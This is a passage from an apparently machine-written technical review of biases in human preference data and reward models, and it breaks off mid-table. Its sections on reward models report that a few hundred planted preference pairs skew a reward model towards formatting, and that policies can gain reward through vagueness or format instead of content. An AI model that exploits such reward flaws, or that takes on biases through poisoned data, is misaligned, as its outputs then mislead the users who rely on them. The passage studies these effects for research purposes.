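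Kumar and colleagues' AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed well with the experts (median 0.60), whereas Jha's judges agreed more with the crowd. The instructions may explain the difference. Kumar's group asked narrow questions and gave the model examples, while Jha asked for an overall preference. Neither study varied the instructions to test whether this would shift a judge's agreement from the crowd to the experts.

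### Experts who differ from one another

A developer who wants expert judgement also has to decide which expert to follow. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied three language technology researchers and six IT industry workers who scored business proposals that AI systems had generated from patents. Judging such a proposal resembles judging a cross-domain answer, because a good proposal has to connect a technology to a market. Between them, the experts scored proposals on six qualities, including technical validity, innovativeness and market size.

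The researchers had a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, predict each expert's scores on 438 test proposals. With no examples, it gave exactly the right score between 2% and 34% of the time, depending on the expert. Fine-tuning it on a few of each expert's scores raised the range to between 22% and 46%. Scores were easier to predict for qualities that were clear from the proposal's text than for those that required outside knowledge or a value judgement.

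Lin and colleagues also asked the experts to describe how they scored. The researchers then edited a model's parameters, first using only an expert's professional background and then adding the expert's stated criteria. Adding the criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts. Experts may rely on knowledge they cannot put into words. They also wrote the descriptions after scoring, so some of their explanations may be invented, like the reasons Wu's participants gave for choices they had not made. A larger model with more examples might do better, so the low accuracy doesn't prove that the experts had no consistent standards.

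*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) gives a more optimistic account. The researchers interviewed senior experts to build AI judges and found that people from different professions emphasised different things but followed broadly similar steps. They then refined the resulting standards until other experts could apply them consistently, so some of the final consistency comes from this refinement.

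The two findings are compatible, because experts can follow the same steps and still prefer different answers. Suppose two raters both give one answer 8 for accuracy and 5 for clarity, and a second answer 6 for accuracy and 9 for clarity. If one rater gives accuracy 70% of the weight, that rater prefers the first answer, by 7.1 to 6.9. If the other weights accuracy and clarity equally, that rater prefers the second, by 7.5 to 6.5, and a single reward model cannot match both preferences.

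### Countries and languages

Comparing raters across countries is harder because people in different places also ask different questions. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through Prolific. Participants typically held six conversations on subjects they chose. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant scored each answer from 1 to 100. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations with 21 models.

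The models' ranking changed with the participants' location. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among people in the United States, a small Llama model seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B seven places higher in Africa. These shifts are among the largest from many comparisons, and are partly due to chance. Kirk and colleagues found that random samples of 100 people were too noisy to separate the ten leading models clearly.

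Each PRISM conversation has only one rater, which creates a deeper problem. Suppose a model wins 60% of its comparisons in one country and 45% in another, a difference of 0.61 in log-odds. People in the first country may like its style more, or they may ask about subjects it handles better. The data give only the total:

$$0.61 = \text{difference in taste} + \text{difference due to the prompts}$$

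Collecting more conversations could not show how much of the difference in ratings between the two countries comes from the raters and how much comes from the items they rated. Researchers need people from both countries to judge the same answers to the same prompts to separate these effects.

Kirk and colleagues reduced the problem by balancing the types of conversation and looking for participants who happened to ask nearly the same thing. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious people asked whether God exists. Preferences still differed in such groups, so topic choice does not explain all the variation between people. But the groups are small, and differences between individuals do not necessarily reflect differences between countries.

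*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) instead used a fixed set of prompts. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of five countries, matched to the national population on characteristics such as age and education. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for help with public speaking, and chose among four answers to each. One was the ordinary answer from a Llama model, and the researchers picked the other three to express different values. Professional translators put the prompts and answers into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi.

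| Country | Share of choices that went to the ordinary answer |
|---|---|
| United States | 61% |
| Italy | 53% |
| France | 51% |
| Brazil | 45% |
| India | 35% |

The gap between the United States and India is 26 percentage points, or about 1.07 in log-odds, which is larger than the bias of 0.7 in the recurring example. Careless clicking could explain part of the gap, since random choices among four answers would pull every country's percentage towards 25%. But if the rest of the Indian choices matched the American ones, about 72% would have to be random to explain the whole gap. Language may also contribute, since Americans read the answers in the original English, while most of the other participants read translations, and half of the Indian participants read Hindi.

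The survey did not trace this gap between countries to differences in values, although people within each country varied widely on the two scales it used. The scales come from international research. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from physical and economic security to self-expression. Zhang, Milli and colleagues suspect that everyday prompts do not bring out the national differences that appear in questions about God or abortion. Their main analysis also left out every choice of the ordinary answer, which removed most of the American choices but only about a third of the Indian ones, so it could have missed values that influenced whether people chose that answer.

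The answers available to raters also limit what any group's ratings can reveal. Zhang, Milli and colleagues had 21 models answer the same prompts in the ordinary way. In 60% to 80% of cases, depending on the model and the value, four answers from a model included none that expressed traditional values or none that emphasised security. Raters who wanted such an answer could not choose one. Similarly, if a model writes four linear answers to the survival question, even a panel of epidemiologists cannot label a cross-domain answer as the best.

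The researchers then built the Community Alignment dataset, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. With that overlap, researchers can tell whether a prompt divides raters in general or one rater has unusual tastes, which PRISM's design does not allow.

The French government's public comparison site has the opposite strengths, because it collects real questions from unpaid visitors. As Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) explain in *compar:IA*, visitors enter any question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote. By February 2026 they had cast more than 250,000 votes, and 89% of the prompts were in French.

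However, visitors can vote without an account, so the data do not show who voted. Schools and universities use the site heavily, and other visitors choose to take part, so the votes may not represent the French public. If French visitors ranked the models differently from users of an English-language site, the cause could be their tastes, their questions or how well each model writes French. The votes are therefore useful for training models in French but not for estimating how French raters differ from others.

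The cultural comparisons also used short answers. PRISM instructed its models to use no more than 50 words, and the answers in the five-country survey were two or three sentences long. The linear answer to the survival question has 47 words and would fit PRISM's limit, but the cross-domain answer has nearly 90. These comparisons therefore can't show whether some cultures are more willing than others to follow a long argument across two fields.

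### Does expertise remove bias or replace it?

Experts can remove errors that come from not knowing the subject, but they may also bring professional habits, which are a shared bias if users do not want them. Salinas and colleagues (2026) had contract-law instructors compare answers and choose the one they would rather give a student, without knowing whether another instructor or a language model had written each answer. The researchers note that a strong answer to a hypothetical case often must show careful reasoning and weigh competing arguments, even when the law is settled.

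That display helps someone learning to reason like a lawyer. A person who only wants to know whether they can cancel a contract may prefer one clear sentence. A developer who used law instructors' labels for both readers would teach the model what makes a good law-school answer.

Large rating projects usually recruit specialists one field at a time. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) describes a dataset of 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 raters. Raters needed a relevant degree for the science and technology tasks, work experience in software for the programming tasks, and fluency for the multilingual tasks. This is a sensible way to find people who can judge an answer in chemistry or Python, but it does not ensure that anyone in the pool can judge how two fields fit together.

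Data cleaning in such projects can also remove the ratings of the few people who spot an error. Three to five people rated each pair in HelpSteer3 on a scale from −3 to 3. Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings closest to one another and dropped the pair if those three were far apart. Suppose five people with science degrees rate the survival answers. Three do not know how doctors count survival and score the pair −2, in favour of the linear answer. Two spot the error and score it 2. The procedure keeps the three matching ratings and discards the two correct ones as outliers. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89, which they attribute partly to this filtering and partly to strict recruitment and quality control.

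The most obvious judge of an answer that combines two fields is someone trained in both, such as a doctor who also works in epidemiology. Such people exist for medicine and statistics, but users ask a general chatbot about far more combinations of fields than any company could recruit for. A panel with one specialist from each field is easier to assemble, but its members, like Bammer's single-discipline reviewers, might not check how the answer connects the fields.

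For some answers, a developer could make the connection a separate task. The cross-domain answer to the survival question depends on three claims:

- Doctors count five-year survival from the date of diagnosis, which someone who works with cancer statistics can confirm.
- Screening brings that date forward, which an oncologist can confirm.
- If both are true, the survival rate can rise even though nobody lives longer.

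A careful layperson who accepts the first two claims can work through the case of the patient who dies at 70 and see that the third follows. The best person to check this step may therefore be someone who reasons well and has time, rather than someone with two degrees.

This works because the connection is a logical step. Lin's experts instead had to judge the link between a patent and its market, which is a forecast about what people will buy. If that task were split up, an engineer could assess the invention and an economist the size of the market, but neither would know whether customers wanted the product. Competent raters may reasonably disagree about this until someone tries to sell the product.

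## Statistical analyses of existing preference data

Recruiting several groups to judge the same answers is expensive, but public datasets already contain hundreds of thousands of labels. Researchers can measure features of the labelled answers, such as length or tone, and estimate which ones predict the raters' choices. This covers far more answers than an experiment could, but the features aren't randomly assigned, so a feature can predict choices without influencing them.

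### Holding other features fixed

Most of these analyses use logistic regression, which has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(\text{A chosen over B}) = \sigma(w_1 d_1 + w_2 d_2 + \dots)$$

Each $d$ is the difference between the two answers on one feature. Its weight $w$ is the change in log-odds when $d$ increases by one unit and the other differences stay the same.

Suppose a dataset has 100 pairs, each with a linear answer and a cross-domain one. In 80 pairs, the cross-domain answer is longer, and it wins 44 of them. In the other 20, the answers are equally long, and it wins only 6. It wins 50 overall, so raters would seem to have no preference if we only counted wins. A logistic regression that includes length finds that being cross-domain lowers an answer's log-odds of winning by 0.85, while the extra length raises them by 1.05.

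The regression can control only for features that were measured. If the cross-domain answers were also worded more clumsily, part of the 0.85 would be a reasonable penalty for the wording.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) fits a regression to preference data and finds that raters were more likely to choose an answer if it matched the user's views. Users are often right, though, so the weight on agreement measures bias only to the extent that the regression also accounts for correctness.

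### Predictable text in HelpSteer

Zhang and colleagues tested whether typicality predicted helpfulness in HelpSteer. They tried to account for correctness by using only the 6,874 pairs with equal correctness ratings.

They measured the typicality of each answer by the average log-probability that a base model, which has had only the initial training on ordinary text, gave to each token. The weight on this average was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07, so chance is very unlikely to explain either result.

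A difference of one unit in average log-probability between two answers is large. The published figures imply that one standard deviation was about 0.62 units for the Llama model. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival had about a 59% chance of getting the higher rating.

Zhang's group then used all 28,283 pairs and added the difference in correctness ratings to the regression. The weights fell to 0.46 and 0.49. But the differences in typicality were about twice as spread out in this larger set, which suggests that answers that differ in correctness also tend to differ more in typicality. Typicality may therefore partly measure quality, since garbled or irrelevant answers may be both improbable and wrong.

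Zhang and colleagues also checked four other datasets with five smaller base models. In samples of 2,500 pairs from each dataset, the preferred answer was the more probable one 54% to 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This is much weaker evidence of bias, because most of these datasets have no separate correctness ratings, and good answers could be more predictable than bad ones. GPT-4 supplied the labels in one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, so that result is not direct evidence about human raters.

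### What else the weight could measure

Matching on correctness leaves other differences in quality, and on a scale with only a few points, answers that are not equally correct can get the same score. Let λ be the amount by which this remaining quality rises with each unit of typicality. The regression then estimates a sum:

$$\text{measured weight} = \alpha + \lambda$$

The ratings alone can't separate the two parts, so 0.57 could be all bias, or 0.17 bias and 0.40 better writing. λ could also be negative, for example if typical answers were more often bland or incomplete, and the bias would then exceed 0.57.

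An answer that is typical for a language model can also be unfamiliar to a rater. A base model has been trained on textbooks that explain why survival rates mislead, so it may assign a high probability to the cross-domain answer to the survival question. A rater who has never come across that argument would still find the answer strange.

An experiment could separate α from λ by rewording an answer to make it more or less predictable without changing its content. One group of people would choose between the versions, and another would check that they were equally accurate and clear. Without such a test, the HelpSteer result is good evidence that typicality predicts ratings, but only suggestive evidence that raters reward typicality for its own sake.

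### From one token to a whole answer

Because the measured weight applies to the average log-probability per token, the bonus for an answer of $n$ tokens is $(\alpha/n)\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The exponent in the sharpening formula then becomes

$$1 + \frac{\alpha}{n\beta}$$

For a 20-token joke with α = 0.57 and β = 0.2, the correct exponent is 1.14. Putting 0.57 straight into the original formula would give 3.85. In the earlier example of ten equally good answers, the correct exponent raises the most typical answer's share from 19% to 21%, while the wrong one would raise it to 66%. For a 100-token answer, the correct exponent is only 1.03.

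Stronger optimisation can still make the effect large. At β = 0.02, the joke's exponent is 2.4 and the most typical version's share reaches 40%. The exponent also varies with length, so these figures apply only when all ten answers are equally long. The loss of variety from training therefore depends on answer length and optimisation strength as well as on the raters.

### Letting an algorithm find the features

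Anyone who tests for typicality or agreement has to suspect it first. *Inverse Constitutional AI*, an earlier method, avoids this by having language models turn preference data into written principles that people can inspect for bias. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, used a different automatic method on seven public datasets:

1. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's.
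2. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to describe each difference with about four features out of a possible 32.
3. A language model looked at five pairs in which a feature was strong and wrote a short description of it. Another model checked the description on 300 other pairs.
4. A logistic regression estimated how well each feature predicted the raters' choices, with the difference in word count held fixed.

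The resulting features captured about two thirds of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. In a sample of 5,000 pairs from the Community Alignment dataset, 60.4% of raters' written explanations matched at least one feature the method had found in that pair, compared with 33.3% for features chosen at random from the rest. Written explanations can be unreliable, as Wu's swapped answers showed, so the match supports the features only moderately.

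Some of the estimated changes in an answer's chance of winning were large:

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking for clarification | +7 |
| Reddit | Gives a definite answer without qualifications | +8 |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion instead of staying neutral | −8 |
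| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

The first three rows suggest that raters would score the cross-domain answer to the survival question lower if they mistook its opening for uncertainty or evasion. The PRISM rows show that raters don't always prefer definite answers. PRISM encouraged people to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion, and many preferred a balanced reply on those subjects.

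These results can't show whether raters prefer a false linear answer to a true cross-domain one. Movva and colleagues tried to remove questions with objectively correct answers, because correctness might be the main influence on raters' choices and the embeddings probably don't capture it. None of the example features in their main results describes whether an answer combines several fields.

### A feature that predicts choices for the wrong reason

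The result on sustainability shows how easily a regression could be misread. Raters apparently rejected answers that mentioned sustainability because the mention was off topic. When Movva and colleagues read the answers, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to what the person had asked. Hostility to environmentalism is a less likely explanation, since three quarters of the Community Alignment raters described themselves as politically left or centre.

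A reward model trained on these choices could still learn to mark down any answer that discusses sustainability, even when the question is about it. Movva's group point out that a model can learn a feature that doesn't cause people's choices. Something similar could happen to answers that bring in a second field. If most of them do so needlessly, raters will be right to reject those, but a reward model might then also penalise the few in which the second field changes the conclusion.

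Controlling only for length also fails to separate the effects of related features. On Chatbot Arena, raters disfavoured answers that avoided sexual content, which could have reflected their dislike of refusals. When the researchers removed pairs that contained an explicit refusal, the effect did not change. Other overlapping features need to be checked separately.

### Opposite preferences in different datasets

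A bias that comes from how people in general process text should appear in most datasets. Raters in all the datasets tended to favour direct, relevant answers and structured formatting, but most other preferences were specific to one dataset, and some changed direction between datasets. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Critical answers that emphasised harms did better on Reddit and worse in Community Alignment.

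That last difference may arise because people in Community Alignment rated replies to prompts they had written themselves, while most Reddit voters read replies to somebody else. This would fit Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that sycophancy is worse when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers. It is weak support, because Reddit also differs in that people write its answers and its readers chose to be there, and because a critical stance towards a topic is not the same as disagreement with the user.

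Developers often train a reward model on several datasets combined. When the preferences in those datasets conflict, the model may learn an average that matches no group of raters, or it may reflect the preferences in the dataset with the most pairs.

Raters' preferences can also differ within one dataset. In Community Alignment, raters overall chose answers written in paragraphs much less often than answers with bullet points, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of raters preferred paragraphs.

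### Raters who contradict themselves

All these regressions assume that raters had a preference to begin with. Ghafouri and colleagues question this, drawing on research into political surveys. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same question months apart often gave such different replies that many seemed to have no opinion. Survey researchers call an answer without an opinion behind it a non-attitude. In other cases, people form a preference only when asked, from whatever the question brings to mind.

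Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for near-duplicates scored by the same person and found 136 pairs whose scores differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale. The prompts were identical in 135 of these pairs, but the answers were identical too in only 65. In the rest, the different scores could have been a reasonable response to different answers.

When the model also had to be the same, 44 cases remained, with an average difference of 35 points. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same reply to "Hello": "Hi there! How can I help you today?" Ghafouri's group classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences formed on the spot. In one of those 14, a person rated a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54. The reply could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the person was thinking about.

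The researchers classified inconsistencies by whether they could imagine anyone having a stable preference about such an answer, so their finding that every inconsistency over greetings was a non-attitude partly reflects their definitions. Scores for the same greeting may also have varied because PRISM participants often scored several models' replies at once. A plain greeting could look poor beside three warmer ones and excellent beside three broken ones.

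The frequency of such contradictions is unclear. In the paper's main analysis, 19.9% of 683 similar pairs from PRISM have inconsistent scores, but in a robustness check at the same similarity cutoff, 54.9% of 43,933 pairs do. The 44 cases can't provide a rate either, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent.

The second dataset, PluriHarms, has 100 people's ratings of how harmful various prompts are, also on a 100-point scale. Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of prompts that they judged equivalent in meaning. On these, 16.7% of raters' score pairs differed by more than 30 points. Two of the pairs had similar rates of large differences but a different pattern of errors:

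| Pair of equivalent prompts | Differences over 30 points | Average ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 22.2% | 48.2 and 49.3 |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 24.2% | 79.6 and 64.7 |

The contradictions about the app went in both directions and nearly cancelled, so more raters would have fixed the problem, but those about the reactor mostly went one way. One version of the reactor question mentioned ignoring alarms and the other mentioned maximising power output, and someone who knows little about reactors might not realise that the second is as dangerous as the first. If so, those raters had an opinion about harm but didn't know enough to recognise it, like a lay rater who wants a correct answer to the survival question but picks the linear one.

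### Why inconsistent raters looked more lenient

For its analysis of whole groups of raters, Ghafouri and colleagues' paper uses a different measure of inconsistency, which doesn't involve repeated or equivalent prompts. Three language models sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as privacy or self-harm. For each rater and theme with at least five prompts, the researchers calculated

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{expected variance for as many of the rater's prompts chosen at random}}$$

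A value near 1 means that the rater's scores varied as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. Most raters were below 1. Raters with higher values tended to give lower harm ratings (correlation −0.65), and the less consistent half rated harm 13.19 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Ghafouri's group conclude that inconsistency is not neutral noise, because it goes with more permissive judgements.

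But prompts on the same theme are not equally harmful, so a careful rater should give them different scores. Suppose two people each rate ten prompts, five harmless and five about self-harm. Both give the harmless prompts 0. The stricter rater gives every self-harm prompt 100, while the other gives them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 according to how dangerous they are. The stricter rater's inconsistency is 0 and the other's is 0.69, even if both would repeat every score the next day. The measure can therefore make lenient people look inconsistent just because they use more of the scale.

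Carelessness could also produce the pattern. On a scale that ends at 100, random clicks average about 50, so they pull down the rating of anything most people consider very harmful, even if the rater has no leaning towards permissiveness. If a prompt deserves 90, someone who clicks at random a third of the time will give it about 77 on average. That 13-point drop is about the size of the gap in the data.

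### Cleaning the data or removing an opinion

Ghafouri and colleagues tested the effect of removing inconsistent raters by splitting the raters at the median consistency. They repeatedly drew five people for each prompt and recorded whether the majority scored its harm above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half reversed the majority label for 17 prompts, while drawing only from the less consistent half reversed it for 11.

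These counts don't make clear what the paper's figure of 18.6% measures. Seventeen prompts would be 18.6% of about 91, while both counts together would be 18.6% of about 150. If the second reading is correct, removing the less consistent half of the raters reversed only about 11% of the labels. Removing a random half would also have reversed some labels, since losing a few raters can change the majority on a prompt that divides people almost evenly. Subtracting those chance reversals would give a better estimate of the effect of inconsistency.

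Removing inconsistent raters doesn't seem to exclude any one demographic group. Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether characteristics such as race, gender, age, education, income or politics predicted the inconsistency of 97 raters, and found at most small effects. But on average, the removed raters consider the prompts less harmful than the other raters do, so a developer who filters them out will train a stricter model.

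Whether that is an improvement depends on what the labels are for. Whether a set of instructions could damage a reactor is a factual question, so removing raters who can't recognise the answer may bring the labels closer to the truth. But people can reasonably disagree about whether a story about cruelty to a cat is too harmful to write. If Coyne's third account applies and the raters represent the public, each of them has a claim to be counted, and a developer would need a better reason to exclude someone than that their scores vary within a theme. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

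Asking people to rate some of the same pairs again would be a fairer test of consistency, but it would not reveal a shared bias. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency checks miss raters who consistently apply a different meaning of "helpful" from the developer's. Someone who always chose the linear answer because it was easy would also pass the test, while someone who began to doubt that answer and changed their mind would fail.

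## Tests on reward models and on models trained with them

The predictions about shared bias assumed that a reward model's scores reproduce the raters' choices. Researchers have tested this by comparing reward models' scores with people's choices. They have also compared language models before and after training to see which biases the policy acquires.

### Answers that differ in one feature

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested how reward models respond to length, structure (such as a numbered list), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and built pairs of answers that differed mainly in that feature. GPT-4o wrote an answer, rewrote it to add the feature, and then rewrote that version to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites because a comparison with the original would have mixed the effect of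 the feature with other effects of rewriting.

Three people judged each pair, and the majority's choice counted. For four of the features, the judges were fluent English speakers in the United States and the United Kingdom, recruited through Prolific. The vagueness questions required knowledge of language technology, so the researchers judged those answers themselves.

Four public reward models trained on the same preference data disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Averaged over the five features, the presence of a feature correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choices but −0.12 with people's. The reward models chose the longer answer 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7% of the time. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%.

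A reward model can therefore exaggerate a bias that people barely have, or acquire one that they don't have. But people favored structured answers about as much as the reward models did, and they chose sycophantic answers slightly more often than the models did.

A reward model could learn to overvalue jargon from its training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, the answer with jargon won 54.4% of the time when only one answer contained any. Some of those answers may have won because they were also more accurate. A reward model that learned to score the vocabulary itself would then reward jargon even when it adds nothing. Movva and colleagues warned of the same kind of mistake in a case where raters rejected irrelevant mentions of sustainability.

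But the people who judged the altered pairs had not labelled the training data. The reward models' 47.5% is closer to the 54.4% in their training data than to the judges' 20.9%, so part of the conflict could come from differences between the judges and the labellers.

The human majority is also an unreliable benchmark for some features. The published agreement rates imply that all three judges agreed on only about 16% of the length pairs and 22% of the sycophancy pairs, compared with 57% of the vagueness pairs. Three judges picking between two responses at random would all agree 25% of the time, though these judges could also call a tie, which makes full agreement rarer. Even a reward model that perfectly captured average human preferences would disagree with many of these majorities.

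The result on vagueness is therefore firmer, and it matters for cross-domain answers. GPT-4o made answers vague by touching on many aspects of a subject without explaining any, and the reward models chose these versions about 61% of the time. An answer to the survival question that mentioned statistics, genetics and health policy but used none of them might score well for the same reason. A policy could then learn to appear to combine fields without doing so.

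### A few hundred biased pairs

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, measured how many biased labels it takes to change a reward model. They removed every pair that contained bold text or lists from UltraFeedback, a dataset that GPT-4 had labelled. They then added pairs whose answers were identical except that the preferred one used bold text or a list. On 200 new pairs of this kind, an unbiased reward model should choose the formatted answer about half the time.

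| Biased pairs added | Bold answer chosen | List answer chosen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

None of these tests added more than about 500 pairs. So few pairs can have an effect because nothing in the rest of the data contradicts them. The answers in each added pair differed only in format, so the reward model could fit the label only by scoring the format. In ordinary preference data, answers differ in many ways and some raters reject bold text, so 500 biased choices would probably have less effect.

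People do show a milder version of this preference. In 49,865 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, 38.8% of the preferred answers contained a list, compared with 31.7% of the rejected ones. Lists can make an answer easier to use, so this difference isn't all bias.

The researchers next used four reward models to label a policy's own answers for DPO. All four resulting policies used more bold text and lists than the starting model, even the one whose reward model was trained without planted pairs. The covariance theorem would predict this if the starting model's formatted answers tended to score higher.

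In a second experiment, repeated training made the bias worse. Some policies kept writing new answers for the reward model to score, while another trained on a single batch. Repeated DPO had produced about as much bias after 20,000 prompts as single-batch training did with 60,000, and the bias kept growing. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues explain that a policy can raise its score more easily by changing an answer's format than by improving its content.

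### Values and styles that reward models favour

Reward models can also lean towards particular moral and cultural views. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 24 questions that people had asked chatbots in PRISM. For each question, GPT-4o wrote two answers that reflected opposite sides of an item in the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. It then rewrote the answers in 16 styles. Four general language models and two trained reward models chose between the answers with no information about the user.

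All six reward models tended to give higher scores to secular answers and to those that put self-expression above physical and economic security. Answers that gave God little importance and showed little national pride scored higher. Of roughly 94,000 survey respondents, 29% held this combination of secular and self-expression values, while 41% combined traditional values with an emphasis on security. A policy trained on these scores could therefore suit the smaller group better.

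As with tone, whether this leaning is a distortion depends on whose judgement the labels should follow. The judges could also have been responding to the quality of the writing, if GPT-4o argued more skilfully for secular positions.

Most of the judges also chose longer, colder and harder-to-read answers, although Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred short ones. The evidence on a preference for confident wording is less clear, because the paper's results section singles out GPT-4.1 Mini, while its discussion section attributes the preference to five of the six models.

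The preference for difficult text is the opposite of what research on processing fluency would suggest. If an answer seems truer to people when it is easy to read, a reward model that copied them faithfully should favour easy text. These judges might instead score the cross-domain answer to the survival question higher because it is harder to read. Ghate and colleagues did not have people make the same choices, so the size of any gap between the judges and human raters is unknown.

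Style mattered even when the judges had a description of the user. In some pairs, one answer matched only the user's values and the other matched only the user's preferred style. When not told which mattered more, the judges chose the answer with the preferred style more often, by about 33 percentage points on average.

### What a reward model inherits

These leanings can come from the initial training of the language model that developers turn into a reward model, rather than from raters. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten leading public reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They scored every token in the vocabulary as a possible reply to each of 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

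Earlier work with this method compared two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model scored variations of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based one scored "Freedom" highest. Across the ten models, those built on Llama gave relatively higher ranks to words about individual achievement, and those built on Gemma to words about relationships. The difference was moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. Even the Llama-based models had more words about relationships than about achievement among their top ten.

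Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the language models themselves, before anyone had turned them into reward models. They used the relationship behind DPO, in which the ratio of two models' probabilities implies a reward. If training had turned Gemma into Llama, the logarithm of Llama's probability for a word divided by Gemma's would show how strongly that training had rewarded the word. Very rare words can have extreme ratios, so the researchers weighted each one by how likely the models were to use it:

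$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\log q - \log p)$$

Here $p$ is Gemma's probability for the word and $q$ is Llama's. If $p$ is one in a billion and $q$ is one in a million, the logarithm of the ratio is 6.9, but the weighted score is only about 0.000003 because both models are very unlikely to produce the word. For the "greatest thing" prompt, "Freedom" had the highest score of all tokens and "Love" had the second lowest.

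A reward model's score can therefore contain a third part:

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + b(x,y) + c(x,y)$$

The new term $c$ is what the reward model inherits from its starting model. Better labels would remove $b$, but they would reduce $c$ only if training on them overrode the inherited associations. Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models with different sources and amounts of preference data, and the difference between models built on Llama and those built on Gemma persisted. But one-word replies are far from normal chatbot answers, and the size of $c$ for an answer like the linear one is unknown.

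### Does a rater's country show in the trained model?

If raters from different countries prefer different styles, a model might also pick up other traits that go with those styles. Cloud and colleagues (2025) showed something similar between models. They gave one model a preference for owls and had it generate lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to favour owls.

A small experiment looked for such a transfer from people. Researchers used DPO to train four copies of a language model with half a billion parameters, each on about 600 preference pairs from PRISM raters in one country (the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile or Mexico). They left out conversations that PRISM had steered towards values or controversy, then compared the models' answers to international opinion surveys with those of people in each country.

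The models did not reliably take on the opinions of their raters' countries. All four were closer to American and British opinion (a similarity of about 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to Chilean or Mexican opinion (0.70 to 0.72). The American and British models matched their own countries slightly better than the others, by about 0.02, while the Chilean and Mexican models matched theirs slightly worse. All these differences were within the margin of error.

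The evidence for a transfer of style is also weak. The American model used more colons and a more varied vocabulary than the British one, and the British model used more question marks. These were the only reliable differences among 22 features, and about one such difference would be expected by chance. A classifier correctly guessed which model had written a text 52.7% of the time. Always guessing the American model would have been correct 51.7% of the time, because it had written 150 of the 290 texts.

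There was also only one model for each country, so any difference between them could have come from chance variation in training. A few hundred pairs and a very small model may be too little to reveal a transfer. The test concerned opinions that were not in the labels. A cultural preference about the answers themselves, such as for a warmer tone, is in the labels and can reach the policy much more directly.

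### Confidence before and after training

Hosking and colleagues compared the assertiveness of models from different developers. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) instead compared one model before and after post-training, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before post-training, the probabilities the model assigned to answers on multiple-choice exam questions closely matched how often those answers were right. The match was worse after post-training, which included RLHF.

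Training can make a policy overconfident even if the raters are unbiased and every label is accurate. Suppose a policy gives one option a probability of 70%, and that option is right 70% of the time. If raters reward only correct answers, the policy gets the most reward by picking that option every time. Training then pushes the option's probability towards 100%, although it is still right only 70% of the time.

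The probability a model gives to an option is also different from the confidence of its wording, since a policy could pick an option almost every time and still describe it cautiously. To measure the effect of raters' preference for assertive language, researchers would need to train the same starting model on two sets of labels, one that reflects this preference and one that doesn't.

### Where variety disappears

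If raters have a typicality bias, preference training should make a model's answers more alike. Other stages of training could do the same. Before preference training, developers usually apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example answers. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured variety after each stage in three versions of Olmo 3, a family of open models. They generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and calculated how much the answers differed in meaning.

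The table gives the changes in variety as percentages of the base model's variety. The last stage was reinforcement learning, mostly on tasks with checkable results.

| Version | Change at SFT | Change at DPO | Change at reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
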